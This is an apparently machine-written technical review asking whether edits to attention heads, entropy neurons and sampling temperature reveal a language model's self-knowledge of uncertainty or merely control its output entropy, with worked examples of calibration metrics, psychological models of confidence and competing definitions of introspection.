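# Do attention-head interventions on uncertainty reveal a language model's self-knowledge or only control of its output entropy?

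## Attention heads, three measures of confidence, and ways to edit a model

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and they often give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. Some researchers try to trace that confidence to particular parts of the network and change it there. They most often edit attention heads, which work in parallel inside each layer and copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Removing a few heads, or turning their output up or down, can make a model much more or less confident, but it is much less clear what such an edit proves. The edit may act on self-knowledge of uncertainty, meaning an internal state that tracks the model's own chance of being right and that other computations use as an estimate of that chance. Or it may only control output entropy, making the distribution over possible next tokens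 sharper or flatter without estimating whether the answer is right.

In *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 5,000 mathematics problems. For each, the model wrote its reasoning, its answer, and a "yes" or "no" for whether it was confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a small classifier to estimate, from the model's activations at layer 18, the probability that a confident answer was wrong. Whenever the estimate reached 0.5, their method multiplied the outputs of the 128 attention heads in the next four layers by factors learned beforehand. This happened only after the model had finished its answer, so the answer stayed the same. The edit changed "yes" to "no" for 82.2% of the wrong answers that had carried a "yes" and 10.8% of the right ones.

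The edit may have let the model report errors it had already registered. But the same result would also appear if these heads simply had some influence over the word "no" and the classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, determined when to use it.

A second experiment uses the word "confidence" for a different measure. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) set the same six to eight heads to zero for every question on multiple-choice tests. They recorded the probability of the model's chosen option and did not ask the model how sure it was.

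### From heads to probabilities

Most of this work relies on a picture of the transformer, the architecture behind these models, that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as a numerical code for the token, and every component adds its output to it. The components are the attention heads and the MLP layers, which process each position on its own. At the top of the network the stream is therefore a sum:

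$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x) + \sum_{\text{MLP layers}} m(x)$$

To compute its term, a head first turns the stream at each position *j*, up to and including the current position *i*, into a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It then takes a weighted average of these vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much position *i* draws on position *j*. Finally, it maps the average back to the size of the stream, $h(x)_i = W_O r_i$, and adds the result to the stream. The positions a head reads from are therefore determined separately from what it copies.

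Heads are convenient to edit because their outputs are added to the residual stream, so removing one means dropping one term from a sum. The effect on the model's output is less simple, because later layers take the altered stream as input and their own outputs change too.

After the last layer the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, as Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$, and the entropy $H$ measures how widely those probabilities spread:

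$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

If only three tokens are possible and their logits are 2, 0 and 0, the leading token has a probability of 0.79 and the entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms, where three equally likely tokens would give 1.10). Halving every logit keeps the same token in the lead but lowers its probability to 0.58 and raises the entropy to 0.98. The model looks much less confident, although the halving uses no information about the question, the answer or the likelihood of error. A component inside the network can have much the same effect through the final normalization, which divides the stream by its own spread.

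### Three measures of confidence

Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer tokens. For a multiple-choice question *x*, Ren and colleagues take the largest probability among the options *y*:

$$c(x) = \max_{y} \, p(y \mid x)$$

Stolfo and colleagues instead use the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, counting low entropy as high confidence. Both measures describe how the model would respond if sampled repeatedly. Tests are needed to show whether either also tracks the model's chance of being right.

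Stated confidence is what a model reports when a prompt asks how confident it is, either as a number or as a category such as "almost certain". Papers often call it verbalized or verbal confidence. It is useful in practice because, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities. But the report is itself made of tokens that have probabilities. Li and colleagues score stated confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the confidence field. An edit that only made those two probabilities more equal would lower the score, regardless of what the model's activations encoded about the mathematics.

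An internal confidence signal is a pattern in the activations that predicts correctness or stated confidence. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The simplest kind computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where *h* is the activation vector, *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier in the Qwen experiment is a linear probe of this kind. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the model uses it, a point *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) makes about probing in general.

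The idea that models have some self-knowledge goes back to two papers from 2022. According to Li et al., Lin et al. found that confidence expressed in words is a meaningful but imperfect signal of correctness, and Kadavath et al. found that models have some ability to judge their own answers. Later work, which Cacioli (2026) reviews in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, often found that stated confidence was too high.

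All of these measures come from a single pass through the model, so it is useful to compare them with one that doesn't. The best known is semantic entropy. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to the same question (ten in their main tests) and group two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They then compute the entropy over the groups, which is zero when all the answers share one meaning and highest when each has a different meaning.

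The method detects answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from its training data. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that declines to answer on every sample also gets a low semantic entropy, although it has expressed as much uncertainty as it could. The paper compares semantic entropy with the uncertainty expressed in the wording of the answers, as judged by another language model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one set of trivia questions, TriviaQA, 0.38 on a second set and 0.05 on a third. An edit can easily change one of these quantities without changing the other.

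### Ways to edit a running model

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most of them mattered little to performance. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another randomly chosen input, as in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024).

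The choice among these edits affects what an experiment on confidence can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning as an activation value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation across inputs. Mean ablation removes only the variation, while zero ablation removes both. A head whose output is almost the same for every question carries almost no information about whether a particular answer is right, but zeroing it removes a constant vector from the residual stream and may still flatten or sharpen the model's output distribution. A fall in confidence after zero ablation is therefore weak evidence that the head carried an estimate of anything. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation, because mean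 ablation often failed to distinguish groups of heads, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is to switch them off completely.

Head gating multiplies a head's output by a chosen or learned number. Nam and colleagues attach a gate between 0 and 1 to every head in the model, just before the output matrix $W_O$, and learn the gates by training on a task while the model's own weights stay fixed:

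$$Z_h = G_h \cdot (A_h V_h)$$

Here $A_h$ holds the head's attention weights and $V_h$ its value vectors. A gate of 0 is zero ablation, and a gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged. They fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head whose gate stays high both times helps with the task, one whose gate stays low both times interferes, and one whose gate follows the pressure is irrelevant. These roles are unstable across training runs. On syntax questions, more than two thirds of the heads in each of four Llama models counted as helpful in at least one of ten runs, but no more than 1.5% did in all ten. A label such as "overconfidence head" may therefore describe what a head does alongside a particular set of other heads, rather than a fixed function. Li and colleagues use a variant in which the learned factor can also amplify a head,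 and the probe's estimate controls how much of the change to apply.

Steering adds a fixed direction $r$ to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Ji and colleagues compute $r$ as the difference between the model's average activations on questions it answers with hedging and its average activations on questions it answers without hedging.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to test what information they carry. For example, Kumaran and colleagues take the activation at one token position from a question on which the model reported low confidence and insert it while the model processes a question on which it reported high confidence. They then check whether the reported confidence falls.

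### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin *m*, and weights each gap by the number of answers $n_m$ in the bin:

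$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \, \bigl| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

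An invented example shows how far calibration and discrimination can diverge. A model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and reports 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Editing the model to report 60% every time lowers its ECE to 0, but its AUROC stays at 0.5 because its confidence is still the same for right and wrong answers. The third row of the table adds a model that is poorly calibrated but discriminates perfectly, reporting 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one.

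| Confidence on 100 answers, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The model in the third row separates right from wrong perfectly and has the worst ECE of the three. The Brier score responds to both properties, but it too rewards the empty edit. If a model always reports a confidence equal to its accuracy *p*, its squared error is $(1-p)^2$ on the fraction *p* of answers that are right and $p^2$ on the rest:

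$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

With *p* = 0.6 that comes to 0.24, down from 0.33. An edit to a few heads can therefore lower ECE or the Brier score without giving the model any new information about its individual answers. Overconfident models' scores are especially easy to improve this way, because almost anything that flattens their output moves confidence towards accuracy.

AUROC can also compare these measures on the same answers. Cacioli tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, on 1,000 trivia questions. It got 57.2% of them right and reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7%. The AUROC was 0.554 for its stated confidence, 0.701 for the entropy of its first answer token, and 0.619 to 0.837 for probes, depending on the layer and token they read. The activations evidently held information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked, though the probes had the advantage of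 training on 2,000 other questions with known answers. The study is a single-author preprint that tested one model with a bare prompt, and stated confidence can be more informative in other settings. Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12 for the stated confidence of the larger Gemma 3 27B, using a prompt that offered named confidence classes.

In the Qwen experiment, editing the heads cut ECE from 21.9% to 11.7% and raised AUROC from 66.5% to 90.3%. Stated confidence in this experiment depends only on the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no". Shrinking every gap by the same factor, or shifting them all by the same amount, would not change how the answers rank, so uniform flattening cannot explain the higher AUROC. Information about particular answers must have reached the confidence field. It probably came through the probe, which was trained on labelled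 errors and controlled when the heads changed. The probe read the model's own activations, so layer 18 contains information that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones. It is harder to tell how much of this information the unedited model uses. Its AUROC of 66.5% suggests that it uses some, but much less than the probe could extract.

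## What self-knowledge of uncertainty would require

A language model's activations may distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but whether it has self-knowledge depends on how it arrives at its confidence. Psychologists face the same problem with people, who also give an answer and then say how sure they are. Psychological models of confidence are precise enough to show which observations distinguish one explanation from another.

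### Readout or evaluation

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider a person who has to say whether something is moving left or right. The true direction *d* is −1 for left and 1 for right. An internal signal, $X_{act}$, determines the answer *a*: the person answers "right" if the signal is above zero and "left" otherwise. The signal available when the person judges the answer is $X_{conf}$, and confidence is the probability that the answer was correct:

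$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{conf}, a)$$

In a first-order account the two signals are identical, so confidence is a readout of whatever chose the answer. Suppose the signal is the true direction plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and both directions are equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X_{act}|/\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 1 and a signal of 0.3, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because any evidence that made "left" more likely would also have made the person answer "left". A first-order system can therefore be unsure of its answer, but it cannot judge that the answer is probably wrong. People make that judgment quickly and often in simple laboratory tasks.

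In a second-order account, a separate computation evaluates the answer. The two signals are distinct but correlated samples of the evidence. The judging part has no direct access to $X_{act}$, so it treats the answer itself as a further clue:

$$P(d \mid X_{conf}, a) \propto P(d \mid X_{conf}) \, P(a \mid X_{conf}, d)$$

In the simplest case, both signals have σ = 1 and their noise is independent. Suppose the person answers "right" but $X_{conf}$ is −1, which on its own gives "right" a probability of only 0.12. A decision-maker with this much noise is correct 84% of the time, so its choice of "right" is evidence that raises the probability to 0.42. This is still below one half, so the person concludes that the answer was probably a mistake. Fleming and Daw describe this inference as computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor.

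Error detection requires some separation between the signal that determines the answer, $X_{act}$, and the signal that determines confidence, $X_{conf}$. This separation can arise more simply in a postdecisional model, where the person keeps receiving evidence after answering, so that $X_{conf} = X_{act} + X_{new}$. If the first signal was 0.3 and the new one is −1, confidence in "right" drops from 0.65 to 0.20. A system that detects its own error therefore uses more than the signal that determined its answer, but it may only have processed the same question for longer.

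Good discrimination is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than error detection. In simulations of all three models, confidence rises with the strength of the evidence when the answer is right and falls when it is wrong. Even a first-order readout therefore ranks right answers above wrong ones, so an AUROC well above 0.5 does not show that the language model evaluated its answer. Good calibration is no stronger as evidence, because Fleming and Daw produced both overconfidence and underconfidence by changing only what the simulated person assumed about the noise in the two signals. An edit could improve calibration by correcting a general assumption of this kind.

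Only the second-order account predicts that answering itself changes confidence. It predicts that people who rate their confidence after answering will be better at telling their correct answers from their errors, and less confident overall, than people who rate it before. An earlier experiment with anagrams found better discrimination, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. In the two experiments of *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, people were better at judging their own performance when they had information about their response, but overall confidence fell in only one experiment.

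Kumaran and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, stated confidence is a readout of the answer's token probabilities. On a second-order account, the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, using partly independent signals. The lower limit of 0.5 does not apply unchanged to language models. With four options, the most likely one may have a probability of 0.3, and a model that samples its answers will sometimes choose one it gave a low probability. A first-order readout would report low confidence in both cases, so stronger evidence for the second-order account would be a model giving one answer the highest token probability and then rating it below an alternative. Even this would not rule out the postdecisional explanation, because a transformer processes its answer tokens through every layer after writing them and can extract new evidence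 from them.

### Competing definitions of introspection

The theories of confidence describe how a judgement might arise. A separate debate is about how much information a model must have that an outsider lacks for its judgements to count as introspection.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately light definition. A self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The model's access to the state need not be direct or better than anyone else's. This definition still excludes many self-reports. For example, one of Google's Gemini models wrote a poem and then, in describing its "creative process", claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the model was most likely imitating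 human descriptions of writing.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, consider the definition too weak. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can now report a fever accurately, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Their own definition therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the system's internal states than any process that is available to a third party and uses no more computation. Without this advantage, they argue, a self-report is no more useful than an outside evaluator's report.

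The two sides apply their definitions to the same example, a model's report of its own sampling temperature. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a high temperature flattens the distribution and a low one sharpens it. It is therefore purely a control on output entropy. It acts after the last layer, so no activation can reflect it until a sampled token has entered the text.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called its sentence simple and factual, and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and answered "high". Both answers were correct, and the temperature had caused them through the style of the text, so Comșa and Shanahan count them as a minimal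 case of introspection. They offer the examples as illustrations and note that the model was not always right. They also raise the objection that any other model could receive the same conversation and respond as if it had written the sentence.

Song and colleagues repeated the exercise with four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), sometimes specifying that it be factual or "crazy". Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second study, these self-reports were no more accurate than the judgements of other models that saw only the prompt and the finished sentence.

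*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes this as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature from the text. The published result is weaker, because neither the self-reports nor the outside judgements beat random guessing. The study found no privileged access, but for the same reason it did not reproduce the thermometer example either. Chance-level reports also fail Comșa and Shanahan's accuracy requirement. The definitions disagree only about cases where the text does reveal the temperature, as in the two sentences about elephants.

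The same indirect route could confound an experiment on attention heads. An edit that flattens the output distribution may make a model's answers more erratic, and the model may then report low confidence because of what it just wrote. Keeping the answer text fixed, as Li and colleagues did in the Qwen experiment, rules this out.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's report of its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must change when the state changes, the state's influence on it must not pass through the model's sampled output, and it must rest on an internal representation of the state as a state. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and add "love"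 only because the stimulation made that word more likely. An edit that raises the probability of "low" in a confidence field could work the same way. Lindsey does not claim to have directly demonstrated the last of the four conditions.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look inside the network for evidence of the causal link. They trained models to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked them to state those preferences. All 64 models in the main comparison chose well, but only half described the preferences accurately. They also estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that accurate reports shared a cause with the choices. A shared cause would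 be harder to interpret for confidence, because a first-order readout shares its cause with the answer completely, while a second-order evaluation should be partly separate from it.

### Carrying, using and representing information

Even privileged access may not be enough for self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could predict its own answer by computing the answer internally and reading off the result. An outsider with only the prompt could not do this, but the model would not be representing anything about its own states. They therefore also require second-order computation, meaning internal states that are about other internal states. For uncertainty, this leaves three possibilities to separate: activations may carry information about correctness, the model may use that information, and it may represent it as a fact about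 itself.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In experiments, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not use those properties for their task. It is also hard to know whether a probe has found the intended feature or another that happened to accompany it in the training data, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes. For instance, a probe for correctness might have learned to detect rare names.

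To establish that a system uses some information, an experiment has to show that changing the information changes the system's behaviour. Many simple regulators would pass this test. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. The strip carries information about temperature, and the thermostat uses it. Singh and colleagues, following the philosopher William Ramsey, argue that calling the strip a representation adds little to this explanation unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

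An attention head could regulate confidence much as a thermostat regulates temperature. Suppose the head responds to rare names in a question and flattens the distribution over the next token. If the model makes more mistakes about rare names, the head's activity carries information about correctness, and the model uses it to become less confident. But the head responds to the question, not to the model's ability to answer it. If the model knew one obscure person's life in detail, the head would still lower the model's confidence about that person. A thermostat has the same limitation, because it responds to the room's temperature and can't detect a fault in its own strip.

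A defender of the regulator can reply that self-knowledge requires only that a state be put to suitable use, not that there also be an inner observer. Comșa and Shanahan cite a 2023 proposal by Kammerer and Frankish, who define introspection as a process by which a system represents its current mental states in a form it can use to control its behaviour. Some philosophers also hold that a state gets its content from its function or use. On that view, a state represents the model's chance of error if it varies with that chance and the model uses it to hedge, decline to answer or check its work.

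This reply is persuasive, but the head that responds to rare names still doesn't qualify, because its use is too narrow. It responds to one cue, has one effect, and gives the wrong result whenever the cue doesn't match the model's reliability. The evidence that Singh and colleagues would accept as stronger is also largely functional. For example, a state that represents abnormal processing should respond to different kinds of abnormality, influence computations such as hedging or calibration, and be distinguishable from the cue that usually activates it. They would still treat a state that passed these tests as open to reinterpretation, whereas a functionalist might say that no further evidence was needed.

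### Four accounts of a successful edit

Suppose that editing a few heads makes an overconfident model less confident and better calibrated. One explanation is output-entropy control, in which the heads affect how peaked the next-token distribution is, whatever the model is writing. Another is report control, in which they affect only the words or numbers that express confidence. The heads may instead pass on cues that a question is difficult or unfamiliar. People sometimes judge their own memory this way, relying on familiarity rather than on the memory itself. Finally, the heads may carry the result of the model evaluating its own answer. The table shows what each account predicts if it alone is true.

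| Account | Entropy of answer tokens | Stated confidence | Discrimination | Abstention | Own and another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-entropy control | Changes, even in text with no right answer | Changes only as the distribution over confidence words flattens or sharpens | Little or no change | Changes only if it depends on token probabilities, and not specifically on errors | Same effect on both |
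| Report control | No change | Shifts by a similar amount for all answers | Little or no change | No change | Same effect on both |
| Cues such as difficulty or familiarity | May change | Falls on difficult or unfamiliar questions | Improves across questions, but not between answers to one question | Rises on difficult questions, including those the model would get right | Same confidence in both if the question is the same |
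| Evaluation of the model's own answer | Need not change | Falls on wrong answers | Improves even between answers to one question | Rises where the model's answer is wrong | Depends on the answer; an advantage for its own requires information beyond the text |

Editing attention heads could lower a model's average stated confidence and improve its calibration without making that confidence any better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. This could happen whether the edit controls output entropy or only the confidence report. Measuring the entropy of the answer tokens can distinguish these two explanations, but only if the edit is active while the model writes its answer. In the Qwen experiment it was not, so the unchanged answers are not evidence against output-entropy control.

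A small gain in discrimination does not rule out output-entropy control either. For example, a model might answer two questions with four options each. On the first, the logits are 1.5 and 0 for two options and far lower for the others, so the leading option has a probability of 0.82. On the second, the logits are 3, 0, 0 and 0, so the leading option has a probability of 0.87. Dividing all the logits by three lowers these probabilities to 0.62 and 0.48, which reverses their order. If the model was right on the first question and wrong on the second, this uniform flattening makes it more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one, without using any information about which was right.

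Cue use and answer evaluation are harder to tell apart. On an ordinary test set, where some questions are harder than others, either would produce better discrimination between right and wrong answers and more abstention on questions the model gets wrong. Separating them requires several answers to the same question, some right and some wrong, or a set of questions that includes hard ones the model gets right and easy ones it gets wrong. A confidence signal based on difficulty would stay low when the model answered a hard question correctly.

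A readout of the answer's token probability can also look like evaluation, because this probability varies between answers to the same question and isn't available to an observer who sees only the text. Wrong answers with high token probability can distinguish the two, since a readout would remain confident while a separate evaluation could still detect the error. Experiments that test whether stated confidence contains more than token probabilities therefore help show which one a model is using.

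Comparing how well a model judges its own answers and another model's is hard to interpret as a test of self-knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues note that a transformer's activations depend only on the preceding tokens, so pasting an answer back into the prompt reproduces the activations the model had when it generated that answer. The same words written by another model would also produce those activations. A model that evaluates how well an answer fits a question should be able to judge someone else's answer too, just as second-order inference treats one's own choice like another person's. If a model judged both kinds of answer equally well, that would therefore count against privileged access, but not against evaluation.

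A cleaner test keeps the text the same and changes the activations. Lindsey placed the unrelated word "bread" in a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models, and the model's later output described the word as an accident. When he also injected a pattern representing "bread" into the activations before that word, the later output described it as intended. The text before that output was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the earlier activations. The experiment tested intention, not correctness, but a similar one could test whether confidence in an answer depends on the activations that preceded it as well as on its words.

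## Changing entropy without estimating reliability

Output-entropy control is the easiest of the four accounts to demonstrate, because anyone with access to a model's logits can change the entropy by dividing the logits by a single number. Researchers have also found neurons and attention heads that change entropy from inside the network, and they understand in detail how some of these work.

### Temperature scaling

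Raising the temperature *T* flattens the distribution but leaves the same token in the lead. When a question has only two options, confidence in the leading one depends on the gap $\Delta$ between their logits:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|\Delta|/T}}$$

If the gaps on two questions are 1 and 3, a temperature of 1 gives confidences of 0.73 and 0.95, and a temperature of 2 gives 0.62 and 0.82. The question with the larger gap has the higher confidence at any temperature. AUROC depends only on this order, so applying a single temperature to all questions can't change AUROC, though it may greatly improve ECE. With more than two options, the order can shift somewhat, as in the earlier example of two four-option questions.

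Engineers use temperature to correct overconfidence. They choose *T* on a set of examples with known answers, then apply it to all other inputs. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a temperature on general instructions and responses and tested it on other datasets. For Llama-2-13b-Chat, an open model from Meta, the fitted temperature cut ECE on trivia questions from 0.150 to 0.065, with accuracy fixed at 67.9%. For the smaller Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ECE fell only from 0.298 to 0.270. Xie and colleagues explain that answer tokens are a small part of ordinary text, so a temperature fitted to all tokens can leave the answers overconfident. Even so, a single fitted temperature is a useful baseline for any edit to attention heads that improves ECE.

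Lower entropy doesn't mean better predictions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of models' own writing with their log loss on human text, which is the average of −log *p* for the token that came next. The two should match. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, entropy was too high and rose as the writing got longer. On prose, models with about 70 billion parameters had nearly the same problem as much smaller ones. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy but increases log loss. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the same two effects and left the largest models with too little entropy.

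### Entropy neurons

Temperature rescales the logits after the network computes them. Neurons in a transformer's last MLP layer can produce nearly the same effect within the network. Each neuron *i* computes a scalar activation $n_i$ from the residual stream and adds $n_i w_i$ back to the stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed output vector.

A few neurons in GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model, have unusually long output vectors that hardly change the logits relative to one another. Training penalizes large weights, so it would probably have shrunk these vectors if they did nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues named them entropy neurons in 2024 after finding that increasing their activations changed the output entropy more than increasing those of other neurons. Stolfo and colleagues then explained this effect.

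GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns the 768 numbers in the residual stream into 50,257 logits. About a dozen directions in the stream have almost no direct effect on the logits, because the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches each direction, drop nearly to zero there. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, so their output makes the stream vector longer without directly moving the logits. The final normalization then divides the vector by its spread, which has grown with its length. This shrinks the part of the vector that does directly affect the logits, and all the logits shrink with it.

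To put this in symbols, let *u* be the part of the centred stream vector that affects the logits and *v* an orthogonal part that the unembedding matrix ignores. Adding *v* changes the logits from *z* to

$$z' = z \, \frac{\|u\|}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2}}$$

This is the same as dividing them by a temperature of $\sqrt{1 + \|v\|^2/\|u\|^2}$.

Suppose the vector has length 3 and a neuron adds an orthogonal component of length 4. The new length is 5, so normalization scales every logit to 3/5 of its old value. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The same token is still the most likely, but its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.54, and the entropy rises from about 0.83 to 0.99 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

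Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by mean-ablating one neuron at a time and measuring how much the model's loss changed. This gave the neuron's total effect (TE). They then repeated the ablation while holding the divisor in the final normalization at its original value, which left only the direct effect (DE). The fraction of the effect that depends on the normalization is

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

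Over 25,600 tokens of web text, the two effects were about equal for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed greatly for six entropy neurons. Rescaling is a common mechanism in entropy neurons, accounting for around 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small can look like an error detector. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the model's loss fell slightly on tokens it had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong, such as when it predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". Stolfo and colleagues describe the neuron as a hedging mechanism. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had a similar effect.

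But flattening produces this pattern even when it is applied regardless of whether the prediction is right. In the example with three logits, it raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.62 if the first token is right and lowers it from 2.41 to 1.82 if the third is right. Any flattening raises the loss a little on confident correct predictions and lowers it more on confident errors. So the pattern shows that the neuron flattens the distribution, but it doesn't show that the neuron's activation depends on whether the model is about to make a mistake.

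### Falling back on word frequencies

The same paper describes a second group, token frequency neurons, whose effect doesn't depend on the normalization. When the context gives little indication of the next token, it is reasonable to predict each token according to how often it appears in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues examined Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, and found that its predictions moved closer to these overall frequencies as its entropy rose.

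They represented the token frequencies as a direction in logit space, using each token's log frequency minus the average log frequency over all tokens. They then ablated neurons as before, but restored the logits' component along that direction to its original value. For some neurons, this removed much of ablation's effect on the loss, so those neurons acted largely by shifting predictions towards or away from the token frequencies.

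One neuron raised the model's entropy by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This brought the model's predictions closer to the true token frequencies, because it had been predicting common tokens more often than their frequency justified.

Unlike a change in temperature, this kind of shift can alter which token is most probable. It could also affect stated confidence, as an edit that strengthened the shift might favour "high" or "low" simply because that word is more common in text.

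### Later tests of entropy neurons

If entropy neurons work through the final normalization, they should stop working without it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer et al., 2025) replaced the divisor in each of GPT-2's normalization steps with a constant, briefly retraining the models after each change. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant divisors.

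That version was also more overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and its ECE was 0.034, compared with probably 0.019. (The paper gives the original's ECE as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues consider the change too large to attribute to a few neurons and suggest that the attention and MLP layers may also have become worse at handling uncertainty. Ordinary retraining with the normalization left in place also weakened the entropy neurons.

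*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, in base models and in their post-trained versions, which had gone through instruction tuning or similar training. It concluded that these neurons cannot explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. That conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison covered the neurons' output weights and not their activations. Post-training could leave a neuron's output weights unchanged and still change when earlier layers activate it.

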